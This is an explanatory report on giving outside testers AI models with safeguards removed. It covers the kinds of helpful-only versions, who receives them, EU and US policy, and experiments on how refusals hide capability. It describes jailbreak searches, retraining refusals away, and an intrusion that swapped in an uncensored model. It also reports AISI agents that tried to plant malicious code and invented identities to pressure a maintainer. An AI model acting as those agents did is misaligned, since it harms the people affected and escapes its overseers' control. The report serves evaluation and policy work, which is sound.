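# Giving outside testers AI models without safeguards: benefits and risks

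## What helpful-only models are and why outside testers want them

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI language model that follows instructions without refusing the harmful ones. Companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, make these versions for their own tests and give government institutes, specialist firms and researchers access to some of them. These outside testers want to know how much the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, which is hard to measure if the model keeps refusing to answer. But a helpful-only model is more dangerous to share than the product on sale, because anyone who gets hold of it can use much the same abilities with little to prevent misuse. Whether to give testers access depends on how much it improves the measurements and how much risk it adds.

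### How a chat model gets its safeguards

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train some safeguards into the model and place others around it as separate software.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer has a neural network repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous body of text and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text and has learned a good deal about virology and network security, but it answers questions unreliably. In instruction training, the developer then shows the model requests paired with good answers and rewards the answers that graders prefer, until it works as an assistant. Refusal training uses much the same techniques to teach the model to decline harmful requests.

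In practice, the training stages can overlap. Developers can mix refusal examples into instruction training, and some safety work begins even earlier. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports experiments with safety measures in pretraining, in which models that received them earlier refused fewer harmless requests. A model trained this way may decline some requests even before refusal training.

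The first outer layer is the system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer places before the user's conversation. Safety classifiers are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block what they classify as harmful. Monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations, often after the fact, and can lead to an account ban. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about its GPT-6 Astra model, describes the same arrangement for cyber misuse: trained refusals, then classifiers, then offline detection and disruption. The model also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk.

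Account bans make it harder to find jailbreaks by trial and error. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent months looking for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past the safeguards on almost any harmful question. By the end, developing one triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they finished. AISI could continue because OpenAI had turned off bans for it.

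Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so every copy of the weights includes them. Classifiers, system prompts, monitoring and bans are separate from the weights and stay on the developer's servers, so a developer can sell the same weights with different safeguards. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two are the same model and only the safeguards around it differ.

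### Three versions under one name

"Without safeguards" can describe three different versions of a model.

A developer can train a pretrained model to follow instructions and skip the training that teaches it to refuse requests. The model then won't refuse what a tester asks, except where it learned to refuse in pretraining. The instruction training is still necessary. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) warn in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that models without any post-training (the training that follows pretraining) are harder to use and generally don't show everything the model could do. A tester given one would underrate its abilities even if it never refused.

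Alternatively, the developer can take a model that already refuses and train the refusals away. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes helpful-only models as ones post-trained to answer any request, even a harmful one, which covers both methods. Removing safeguards can be incomplete. For its biological and chemical tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier snapshot, a copy saved partway through training, with its "harmlessness safeguards removed", and found that it still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions. Underperformance is harder to detect than refusal because it looks the same as inability in the transcript.

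A helpful-only model is trained differently from the public model, and its abilities can differ too. Anthropic suspects that some faults its expert testers noticed, such as dose figures that turned out to be guesses, may be more pronounced in the helpful-only variant. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the helpful-only version scored a little lower than the ordinary one on predicting the behaviour of altered proteins (0.35 against 0.40) and a little higher on predicting which coronaviruses enter which cells (0.45 against 0.42).

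The remaining option is to give testers the released model, or a late draft of it, with the outer filters off. This model still has all the refusal behavior it learned in training. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested both a pre-release version of Astra and a helpful-only one, and OpenAI turned off its production classifiers for the capability tests. The pre-release model still refused some questions, so SecureBio had to correct its scores by counting only the questions the model had answered.

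| Version | Trained refusals | Classifiers and system prompt | Logging, monitoring and bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction training only, no refusal training | None, except what pretraining left | The developer decides; capability tests call for them to be off | Possible while the model stays on the developer's servers |
| Refusals trained away | Mostly gone; traces can remain | The developer decides; capability tests call for them to be off | Possible while the model stays on the developer's servers |
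| Released model, outer filters off | Intact | Classifiers off or relaxed; the system prompt may stay | Possible while the model stays on the developer's servers |

Developers' descriptions don't always keep these categories distinct. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none, yet reports that it refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so it belongs in the bottom row of the table. OpenAI labels SecureBio's unrestricted Astra "bio-railfree (helpful-only)", which suggests that OpenAI removed the safeguards for biology and perhaps little else. The difference matters for risk as much as for measurement, because a leaked copy of the bottom-row version would still refuse many requests, at least until someone modified it.

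### Measuring ability and testing protections

Outside testers run capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and safeguard tests, which check whether its protections hold when somebody tries to get past them. They sometimes do both on the same model, but the two jobs have different requirements.

A refusal counts as a failure in a capability evaluation, so safeguards lower the score. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 48.44% on a set of 156 questions about what went wrong in laboratory procedures, and 63.46% after adjusting for refusals. This kind of adjustment works reasonably well for a question-and-answer test, provided the refused questions were no harder than the rest. It does little for a long task in which one early refusal ends the attempt.

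Outer filters can lower a model's score and, worse, obscure which model is being tested. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, the June 2026 model that preceded Fable 5.1. It adds that professional testers could not readily tell whether the strong model or a lesser one under the same name was answering them. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to the lesser model was 100%.

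Testing only the public version of a model, with its safeguards on, can miss what the model can do when those safeguards fail. An attacker who finds a jailbreak, or who steals the weights and runs them without the classifiers, can use those abilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger as false negatives, meaning dangerous abilities that the tests miss. A developer who underestimates a model's abilities may also give it weaker safeguards than it needs.

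Refusals also get in the way of human testers. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had a panel of specialists work through biological scenarios they had devised, using a helpful-only model, and rate how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. If the model had refused, they would have spent their time rephrasing questions. Some capability evaluations don't need a helpful-only model, though. Anthropic ran its automated tests of skills relevant to novel biological weapons on the final Mythos 5.1, and used the helpful-only snapshot only for work where refusals had lowered the results.

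Models without safeguards are useful even for testing safeguards, although the final tests must be run with the protections on. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a range of models from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against progressively stronger defences. Helpful-only models also helped them score precisely how harmful an output was. OpenAI let AISI disable selected layers of protection and read the reasoning of the program that monitors for misuse.

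All this makes the search for weaknesses faster, but safeguard testers could still attack the finished product from outside, as criminals do. Capability evaluators have no such fallback when a model refuses, because they need to measure what it can do without restrictions. Capability evaluation is therefore the main reason to lend out models without safeguards, and convenience in safeguard testing is a weaker reason to take the same risk.

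### Depth of access and level of safeguards

People often speak of "deeper access" as if it meant fewer safeguards. Charnock and colleagues sort access by how much of the model's workings the tester can reach. With black-box access the tester types prompts and reads the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word, and some ability to train the model further. White-box access opens the internal calculations in full. (The same paper groups these, with information and time, into access levels AL1 to AL3.)

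Helpful-only models and disabled classifiers both appear in its black-box category, but how much of a model a tester can see is separate from how readily the model refuses. A biologist with only a chat window may be using a model that refuses nothing, while a researcher who can trace every internal signal may be studying one that refuses as the public version does. Someone who wants help with an attack would find the chat window on the helpful-only model far more useful than a view of the internals. Access to the internals mostly risks exposing the developer's secrets and, in the extreme, the weights, which Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with enough access might partly reconstruct. The two scales overlap when a tester can retrain a model freely, because retraining can change how readily it refuses.

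Under hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and the tester sends requests to it, so the developer can record the use, limit it and cut it off. A tester who has the weights can run the model on their own machines indefinitely, and nobody can take the copy back. Charnock and colleagues point to interfaces that allow deep access by exposing some of the model's internals without handing over the weights. Hosting does not guarantee oversight, though. OpenAI has given some outside evaluators "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it does not keep the exchanges. This protects a tester's confidential questions but leaves less of a record if the tester misuses the model.

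### Who the testers are

Governments run the best-equipped programmes. AISI has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings. Even AISI does not always get access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.

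Specialist organisations cover particular dangers. SecureBio works on biology, Irregular on offensive hacking, and METR on how long a task a model can complete alone. Ahmad and colleagues also include academic groups, individual experts and public contests that pay prizes for successful attacks. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. By default it gives them the model intended for release, and it reserves helpful-only versions for evaluations that require them. Testers differ a good deal in how well they can protect a model. A government laboratory with classified facilities can keep one more secure than a virologist in a university office can, though both may have good scientific reasons to ask for the same version.

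### Three routes to harm

A tester may misuse a helpful-only model. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to get help with a cyberattack. The evaluator needs no jailbreak and has an excuse for asking dangerous questions, so the misuse is harder to detect from the logs.

Someone other than the tester may obtain a helpful-only model by taking over the tester's account or copying the model's weights. The developer can close a stolen account once it notices the theft, but it can't take back stolen weights. How much harm stolen weights add depends on what the thief could already have done with other tools.

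The model itmay also act badly during a test, even when nobody intends harm. For models that are good at hacking, OpenAI treats this as a separate danger from malicious users, and applies the concern to internal development as well as release. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in its tests had tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and had invented online identities to pressure its maintainer (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). SecurityBrief UK reported that the configurations involved were not commercially available. Vetting the testers does not prevent this kind of failure. Protection has to come from the model's training, live monitoring, and the sandbox, the isolated computer environment that is supposed to keep a test away from the outside world.

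## What company reports and government rules say about who gets them

Developers have confirmed giving models with some or all safeguards off to two government institutes, a nonprofit and at least one panel of specialists. Most of the evidence comes from the developers' blog posts and system cards (reports published alongside new models). Few public rules govern the practice. A European code calls for developers to provide such versions to independent evaluators, while the United States has a voluntary testing framework that the White House has not published. Access can also change quickly. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers, then reversed the request within weeks.

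### Confirmed cases

In each of these cases, a developer or a government agency has said that the tester worked with some safeguards off.

| Model | Tester | Safeguards off | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, pre-release version | SecureBio | Production classifiers; trained refusals stayed | Biological capability tests | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, "bio-railfree (helpful-only)" | SecureBio | Production classifiers, and trained refusals at least in biology | Biological capability tests | OpenAI |
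| GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | Panel of specialists | Trained refusals | Rating the model's help in biological scenarios | OpenAI |
| OpenAI models, 2025 | AISI | Account bans and selected layers of protection | Safeguard tests | OpenAI |
| Claude models, 2025 | AISI and CAISI | All of them, in the least protected version | Safeguard tests | Anthropic |
| Not stated | CAISI | "Reduced or removed"; which ones is not stated | National security evaluations | NIST |

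The CAISI programme in the last row may be the largest, but its public description is the vaguest. NIST doesn't name the models, list the safeguards that developers removed or say how long access lasted, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI had helpful-only models or released models with the filters off. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations doesn't show how often developers provided a model without safeguards, because they do so "frequently" rather than always and the total may include tests of models already on sale.

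NIST says that evaluators from government bodies outside CAISI can also join the tests, and that they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of interagency experts. This brings in specialist knowledge, but it also means more people whose accounts somebody could steal or misuse.

CAISI's agreements now cover five developers. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, signed in May 2026 along with Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, which began in 2024, were continuing under updated terms. The agreements make it possible for Google to lend CAISI a Gemini model without safeguards, but they don't show that it has. CAISI's statement that developers "frequently" do this is about developers as a group.

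Britain's AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. Anthropic has confirmed that some of those assessments used models without safeguards, but this total also includes every kind of test, so it doesn't show how many did.

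A report of outside testing is weak evidence that the tester had a version without safeguards, and how weak depends on the test. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that METR's tests supported Anthropic's view that the model was well short of automating AI research. An ordinary version would seldom refuse AI research tasks, so METR could have done much of its testing with the safeguards on.

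AISI's work on Claude Opus 5 is a more likely case of testing without safeguards. Anthropic reports that AISI tested the model on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It also says Opus 5's cyber safeguards match those of Claude Fable 5, apart from one relaxation concerning vulnerabilities in source code. A model with those safeguards on would probably have been a poor subject for a test of attacking networks, so AISI likely had some of them off, though this is inferred from the kind of test and not recorded.

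The distinction matters more as models improve. Anthropic wrote that "the unsafeguarded Mythos 5 can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in chemical and biological work. It still placed the model below its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

### How long testers have

How long testers have a model affects both how well they can measure it and how much it is exposed. Charnock and colleagues surveyed published evaluation reports and found that outside evaluators generally get days rather than weeks. AISI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests whether models covertly pursue goals of their own, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other arrangements range from no access before release to more than 20 business days. AISI spent months searching for jailbreaks in OpenAI's models, which is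 unusually long.

An evaluator with a few days can run existing tests but has little chance to design new ones for the model. If a faulty tool or an unexpected refusal spoils a run on the fourth day, there may be no time to repeat it. Charnock and colleagues note that longer evaluations take up the developer's staff time and can delay a release, so the pressure to keep them short is partly commercial.

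A short period of access also leaves less time for anyone to exploit a stolen account. That helps only with hosted access, since nobody can recall copied weights.

### Vetted customers

Some outsiders who are not testers now also get leading models with fewer safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. In November, it invited organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the public Fable 5.2 without its strong safeguards in those two fields (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

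This affects how much risk tester access adds. If a security company can already use Mythos 5.2 for its daily work, lending the same version to a government institute adds one more vetted user among many. Lending a helpful-only model is different, because the customers' version still has its refusal training. When Anthropic tested how well the earlier Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, it used a helpful-only version alongside the normal one, which suggests that the version for vetted users was not unrestricted enough for every measurement.

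### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to a public rule on the subject. Signing it is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed.

The code's provisions on monitoring models after release cover safeguard-free variants. For each serious risk, signatories are to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures against that risk, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. Signatories need not do this if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full assessment.

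That is a considerable commitment, but it leaves much to the developer's discretion. A company that has never made a helpful-only version can offer its least protected version, which may still refuse many of an evaluator's questions. The developer also has a large say in how many evaluators are adequate and who is qualified.

The code's general standard for evaluators, "appropriate" access, is looser still. Charnock and colleagues criticise it for giving companies and evaluators little idea of what to provide. Under the code, "appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". Charnock and colleagues suggest matching these to their own three access levels.

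AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". For a test of whether a model can design a pathogen, that arguably means access to a version that won't refuse the task. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, neither AEF-1 nor the European code specifies when each form of access is necessary, so a developer and an evaluator could interpret the same requirement differently.

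### The American framework

The American approach began with an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It called for a voluntary process for AI companies to share models with the government 30 days before a broader release, as *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported later that month. The order also ruled out turning the process into a licensing regime.

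In practice, the government was controlling access before the process existed. It sent Anthropic an export control directive, after which Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of new models, although OpenAI executives said no voluntary framework was in place yet. By July, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

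The White House completed the framework in early August. It consists of cybersecurity tests, voluntary for companies, that measure how well a model can carry out attacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Its stated purpose does not include biological and chemical dangers, which account for most of the confirmed cases of access to models without safeguards.

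The process applies only to closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). This limit makes some sense for access, because government testers can download published weights and train the refusals away themselves, but they depend on the developer to provide a version of a closed model that doesn't refuse.

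The White House announced that it had finished the framework but decided not to release it, so the public doesn't know whether it asks for versions of models without safeguards. *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, covered the decision and the responses to it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). TechCentral.ie reported that it was unclear how the government would implement or enforce the process.

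The dispute reached the courts within a month, with federal agencies sued amid allegations that the administration could use the framework to hide manipulation and corruption (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 3 September 2026). Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, was among the critics. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

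There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker might learn which weaknesses worried the government most. Those reasons apply less strongly to the terms of access, such as which safeguards are removed, how long the government may use the model and who is responsible for a leak. CAISI had already disclosed in May, without revealing any tests, that it receives models with reduced safeguards.

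It is hard to test the hacking ability of a model that refuses to hack, so the framework probably relies on versions without safeguards at least some of the time. If it does, government evaluators may now hold such versions of every major closed American model in the weeks before release, when defenders elsewhere have had no chance to prepare for the models' abilities. The public cannot check how the government protects these versions.

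### The request about British testers

AISI has no legal right to see a model before release, but the leading developers have voluntarily let it test theirs. The events of September 2026 showed how easily another government could interrupt this arrangement.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and described this as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. OpenAI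 and Anthropic declined to comment.

Anthropic had kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI earlier that month. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a major model had skipped the institute's pre-release tests, and that British officials feared American companies were turning protectionist. Anthropic did give the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In its announcement of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners, which suggests the decision was not entirely its own.

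On 22 September, Anthropic released its next model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released its next two, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described these as the models that AISI would not get to test under the White House request.

The restriction was short-lived. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four weeks later. Its system card has a section on testing by AISI, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the institute appears to have regained access to Anthropic's strongest public model. The section is in the chapter on alignment, which covers how the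 model behaves rather than what it can do. Alignment tests need a model with its normal training, so the section is not evidence that AISI received a helpful-only version.

The Straits Times' account of the reversal mentions only new models, not versions without safeguards, but the reported request would have covered those versions too. American officials wanted to delay foreign access to new abilities until they had secured their own systems. That concern applies even to models that refuse some requests, and most strongly to a version that refuses none.

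The delay would have made AISI's measurements worse, because an institute that has to wait for the public release starts with a version that has safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of requests can leave evaluators with too few runs for reliable statistics. AISI could still have asked for a helpful-only version afterwards, but the public would already have had the model by the time AISI found a dangerous ability.

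### Refusals and security

Developers' reports mainly record tests that took place. The public learned from a newspaper that AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1. Smaller testers get less press attention, and if a company turns down a virologist who wants a helpful-only model, neither has much reason to announce it. The confirmed cases therefore don't show what share of requests succeed, or whether companies usually refuse because of security, cost or fear of a bad result. The list of testers who got access may also make the system look more open than it is.

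Most public information about security concerns the developers' own premises. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers weight protection and sandboxes for training and evaluation in an appendix on monitoring internal use. Those measures can protect a hosted model's weights while an outsider tests it, but they do little to stop people at the tester's office from sharing a password or copying out dangerous answers.

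Hurel and colleagues studied the security of outside access through workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They concluded that the risks "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised", and that as a result developers restrict access out of caution while evaluators lack information they need. Google supported the project and developers took part in the workshops, so the study reflects developers' concerns as well as testers'. But it covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers, not government testers such as AISI and CAISI, whose access to unprotected models is the best documented.

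President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. If the requirement covers the accounts and model copies that testers hold, US officials would at least learn when one of them leaks.

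## Experiments on how much safeguards hide in capability tests

Suppose a tester has only the safeguarded version of a model and gives it 100 questions about dangerous biology. The model refuses 30 of them and gets 42 of the other 70 right. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scores 42%. But if it could have answered all 30 refused questions correctly, its true score would be 72%. If the danger threshold is 50%, the tester can't tell whether the model is above or below it.

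The gap between the lowest and highest possible scores equals the share of questions the model refuses, so asking more questions of the same kind doesn't shrink it. Many testers score only the questions the model attempted, which gives 60% here but assumes the refused questions were no harder than the rest. The model would need to answer only 8 of the 30 refused questions correctly to reach the threshold, and on a multiple-choice test with four options it could expect to get 7 or 8 right by guessing.

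OpenAI has run into almost the same problem. It tests models on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to create a biological threat. Its threshold is 80%, the score that the experts' most common answers would get. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% when refusals counted as failures, and 83.8% when refusals and deliberately incomplete answers counted as successes. Leaving those answers out would give almost exactly 80% (65 divided by 81.2). According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.3-Codex also score above or below the threshold depending on how refusals are counted. The ambiguity mattered little for GPT-5.4, because OpenAI anyway gave it the "High" label in biology, which is for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.

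Testers don't agree on how to count refusals, which makes scores from different sources hard to compare. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for computer security, counts refused runs of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, as failures. Its software can end a run at the first refusal it detects. Other teams drop refused runs from the average, and some publish both figures.

### Which tests set off refusals

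How much safeguards hide from a tester depends heavily on the task. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) ran eight models ten times on each of three biology tasks that involve writing code. The tasks were to design DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, to disguise such fragments so that they pass the checks DNA sellers run on orders, and to program a laboratory robot. Biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience spent a total of 175 hours attempting the same tasks.

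Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the disguising task, and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. The researchers had worded the prompt to conceal its purpose, but the models recognised it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which seldom refused, scored 0.78, while the human experts averaged 0.22. The three models that always refused have no score, so it is unclear from these results whether they would have done better or worse than Gemini.

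Only GPT-5.4 refused anything on the robot task, and the safeguarded models gave Liu and colleagues usable results. The fragment design task fell in between. Claude Opus 4.6 refused more than half of the attempts and got a perfect score on the rest, but the researchers marked the result as low-confidence.

SecureBio found a similar divide when it tested GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026. OpenAI had turned off the biology classifiers, but the model still had its trained refusals. On SecureBio's four tests of expert knowledge, the model refused nothing on two, 0.1% on a third and 4.9% on the fourth, so refusals could have lowered each score by at most five percentage points. But it fully or partly refused 23% of the attempts at disguising DNA fragments, and it refused so often on ABLE, a set of nine protein-design tasks, that SecureBio had trouble drawing conclusions.

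Some of those refusals were also hard to classify. On one ABLE task, GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run but still earned points because it then researched an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria. Counting these runs as zero would have understated the help the model provided. SecureBio's corrected score excluded them, which left no runs to score for that task.

Refusals also make it harder to compare models. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 both outscored GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, counting only the questions they answered. Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the test and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. They may know more than GPT-5.5, or they may have refused the harder questions.

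How much safeguards hide varies just as much in cybersecurity tests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI's o3 refused only 0.7% of the time in their hacking tests, so they didn't use a helpful-only version. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) used 20 challenges that targeted American infrastructure, and GPT-5.2 refused 62% of its runs. Only 13 of those refusals came after the model had shown any awareness that it was working on a live production system. A tester who relied on a safeguarded model would therefore lose almost no runs to refusals in the first set of tests, but most of them in the second.

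If a model's outer filters cause its refusals, turning them off may restore much of what a tester loses. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares models on 141 biology prompts, in groups that vary the level of risk but keep the same framing. The odds of refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service than elsewhere, although the margin of error is wide. Almost all of Anthropic's clear refusals (99.8%) carried the same reason code, which suggests that they came from the service around the model more than from its weights. This fits Anthropic's practice of putting different safeguards around the same model, as it did with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A tester might be able to measure most of such a model's capabilities with the filters off and the refusal training still in place.

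A model's refusal rate does not measure its ability. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) scores models on how likely their biological output is to work as something harmful. More capable models scored higher even after controlling for refusal rate (a rank correlation of 0.82). A developer could therefore release a more dangerous model with the same refusal rate as its predecessor.

### The same model with and without refusals

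The best evidence comes from tests that run the same model with and without safeguards. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI supplied the version it planned to launch and a "railfree" variant without outer filters or trained refusals. The launch version refused the DNA-disguising task outright. The railfree variant set a new high score, and in most attempts it found a known way past one commercial screening program. SecureBio judged the method inconvenient for a criminal to use in practice.

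OpenAI had turned off its biology filters for the whole assessment, so the launch version's refusal came from its training. A tester given that version with only the filters off would have learned nothing about this ability. This makes the case for helpful-only access stronger than *RefusalBench* suggests. It also shows that how much safeguards hide differs between developers, and probably between models from the same developer.

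The same pair of models differed much less on ReproBAIT, a test in which an agent must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper describing it. SecureBio reports that the launch version recovered 82% of the original tools' performance, and OpenAI reports 85% for the railfree variant, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

Removing refusals can also show that a model is less capable than people feared. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself, the fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version tried but performed well below the level needed. Anthropic could not have ruled out the ability from the refusal alone.

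Wallace and colleagues ran a more elaborate comparison at OpenAI before the company published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so the researchers wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. They trained the model to stop refusing requests and found that it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version further on biology and web browsing, and another on hacking.

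The released model scored zero on a test of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. The retrained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Removing refusals explains only part of this gain, since the retrained model had also learned more biology and had a browser. The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals. The released model refused little on their other biology tests, which ask about ordinary laboratory work. On finding faults in laboratory procedures, even the retrained model scored below the experts.

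Removing refusals did not improve the model's performance on hacking tests, because the original model had never refused them. The extra training raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, but within the margin of error. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble with software tools and other general weaknesses.

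The study affected OpenAI's decision to release the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained versions didn't reach the High threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The group could not have drawn that conclusion from a model that scored zero because it refused to answer.

Another comparison comes from November 2026, when an intruder replaced a model on the servers of Prime Intellect, a company that runs AI models for customers. For just over two days, some requests for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went to a publicly available copy with its refusals removed. *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that, in Prime Intellect's tests of the copy, refusals fell from 98 of 100 harmful prompts to 1 on one standard test, from 304 of 313 to 2 on another, and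 from 198 of 240 to none on a third. Scores were unaffected on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and τ-bench, which tests how well an agent uses software tools.

This is good evidence that removing refusals doesn't have to damage a model's general abilities, although such damage is a common worry about helpful-only versions. It doesn't show how much refusals hide a model's dangerous abilities in tests, because a safeguarded model would answer nearly all the questions in those two benchmarks anyway.

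| Model | Test | Refusals intact | Refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Disguising DNA fragments | Refused outright | Highest score SecureBio had recorded |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Rebuilding biological AI tools | 82% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Running an influence campaign | Refused | Well below the level needed |
| gpt-oss-120b | Long-form questions on biological threats | 0% | Above the expert baseline of about 20%, with extra training |
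| gpt-oss-120b | Professional hacking challenges | Never refused | Slightly higher, within the margin of error, with extra training |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Science questions and tool use | Normal scores | Unaffected |

The results in the table come from seven tests on four models, and developers and testers chose which results to publish, so they don't support an average figure for how much safeguards hide. They show that safeguards can hide all of a model's capability on tasks that look openly dangerous and almost none on tasks that look like ordinary science or programming, even when both kinds of task matter for the same threat.

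### Testing through jailbreaks

A tester without a helpful-only model can try to jailbreak the safeguarded one. This takes time (AISI spent months working on OpenAI's defences), and the jailbreak may make the model's answers worse.

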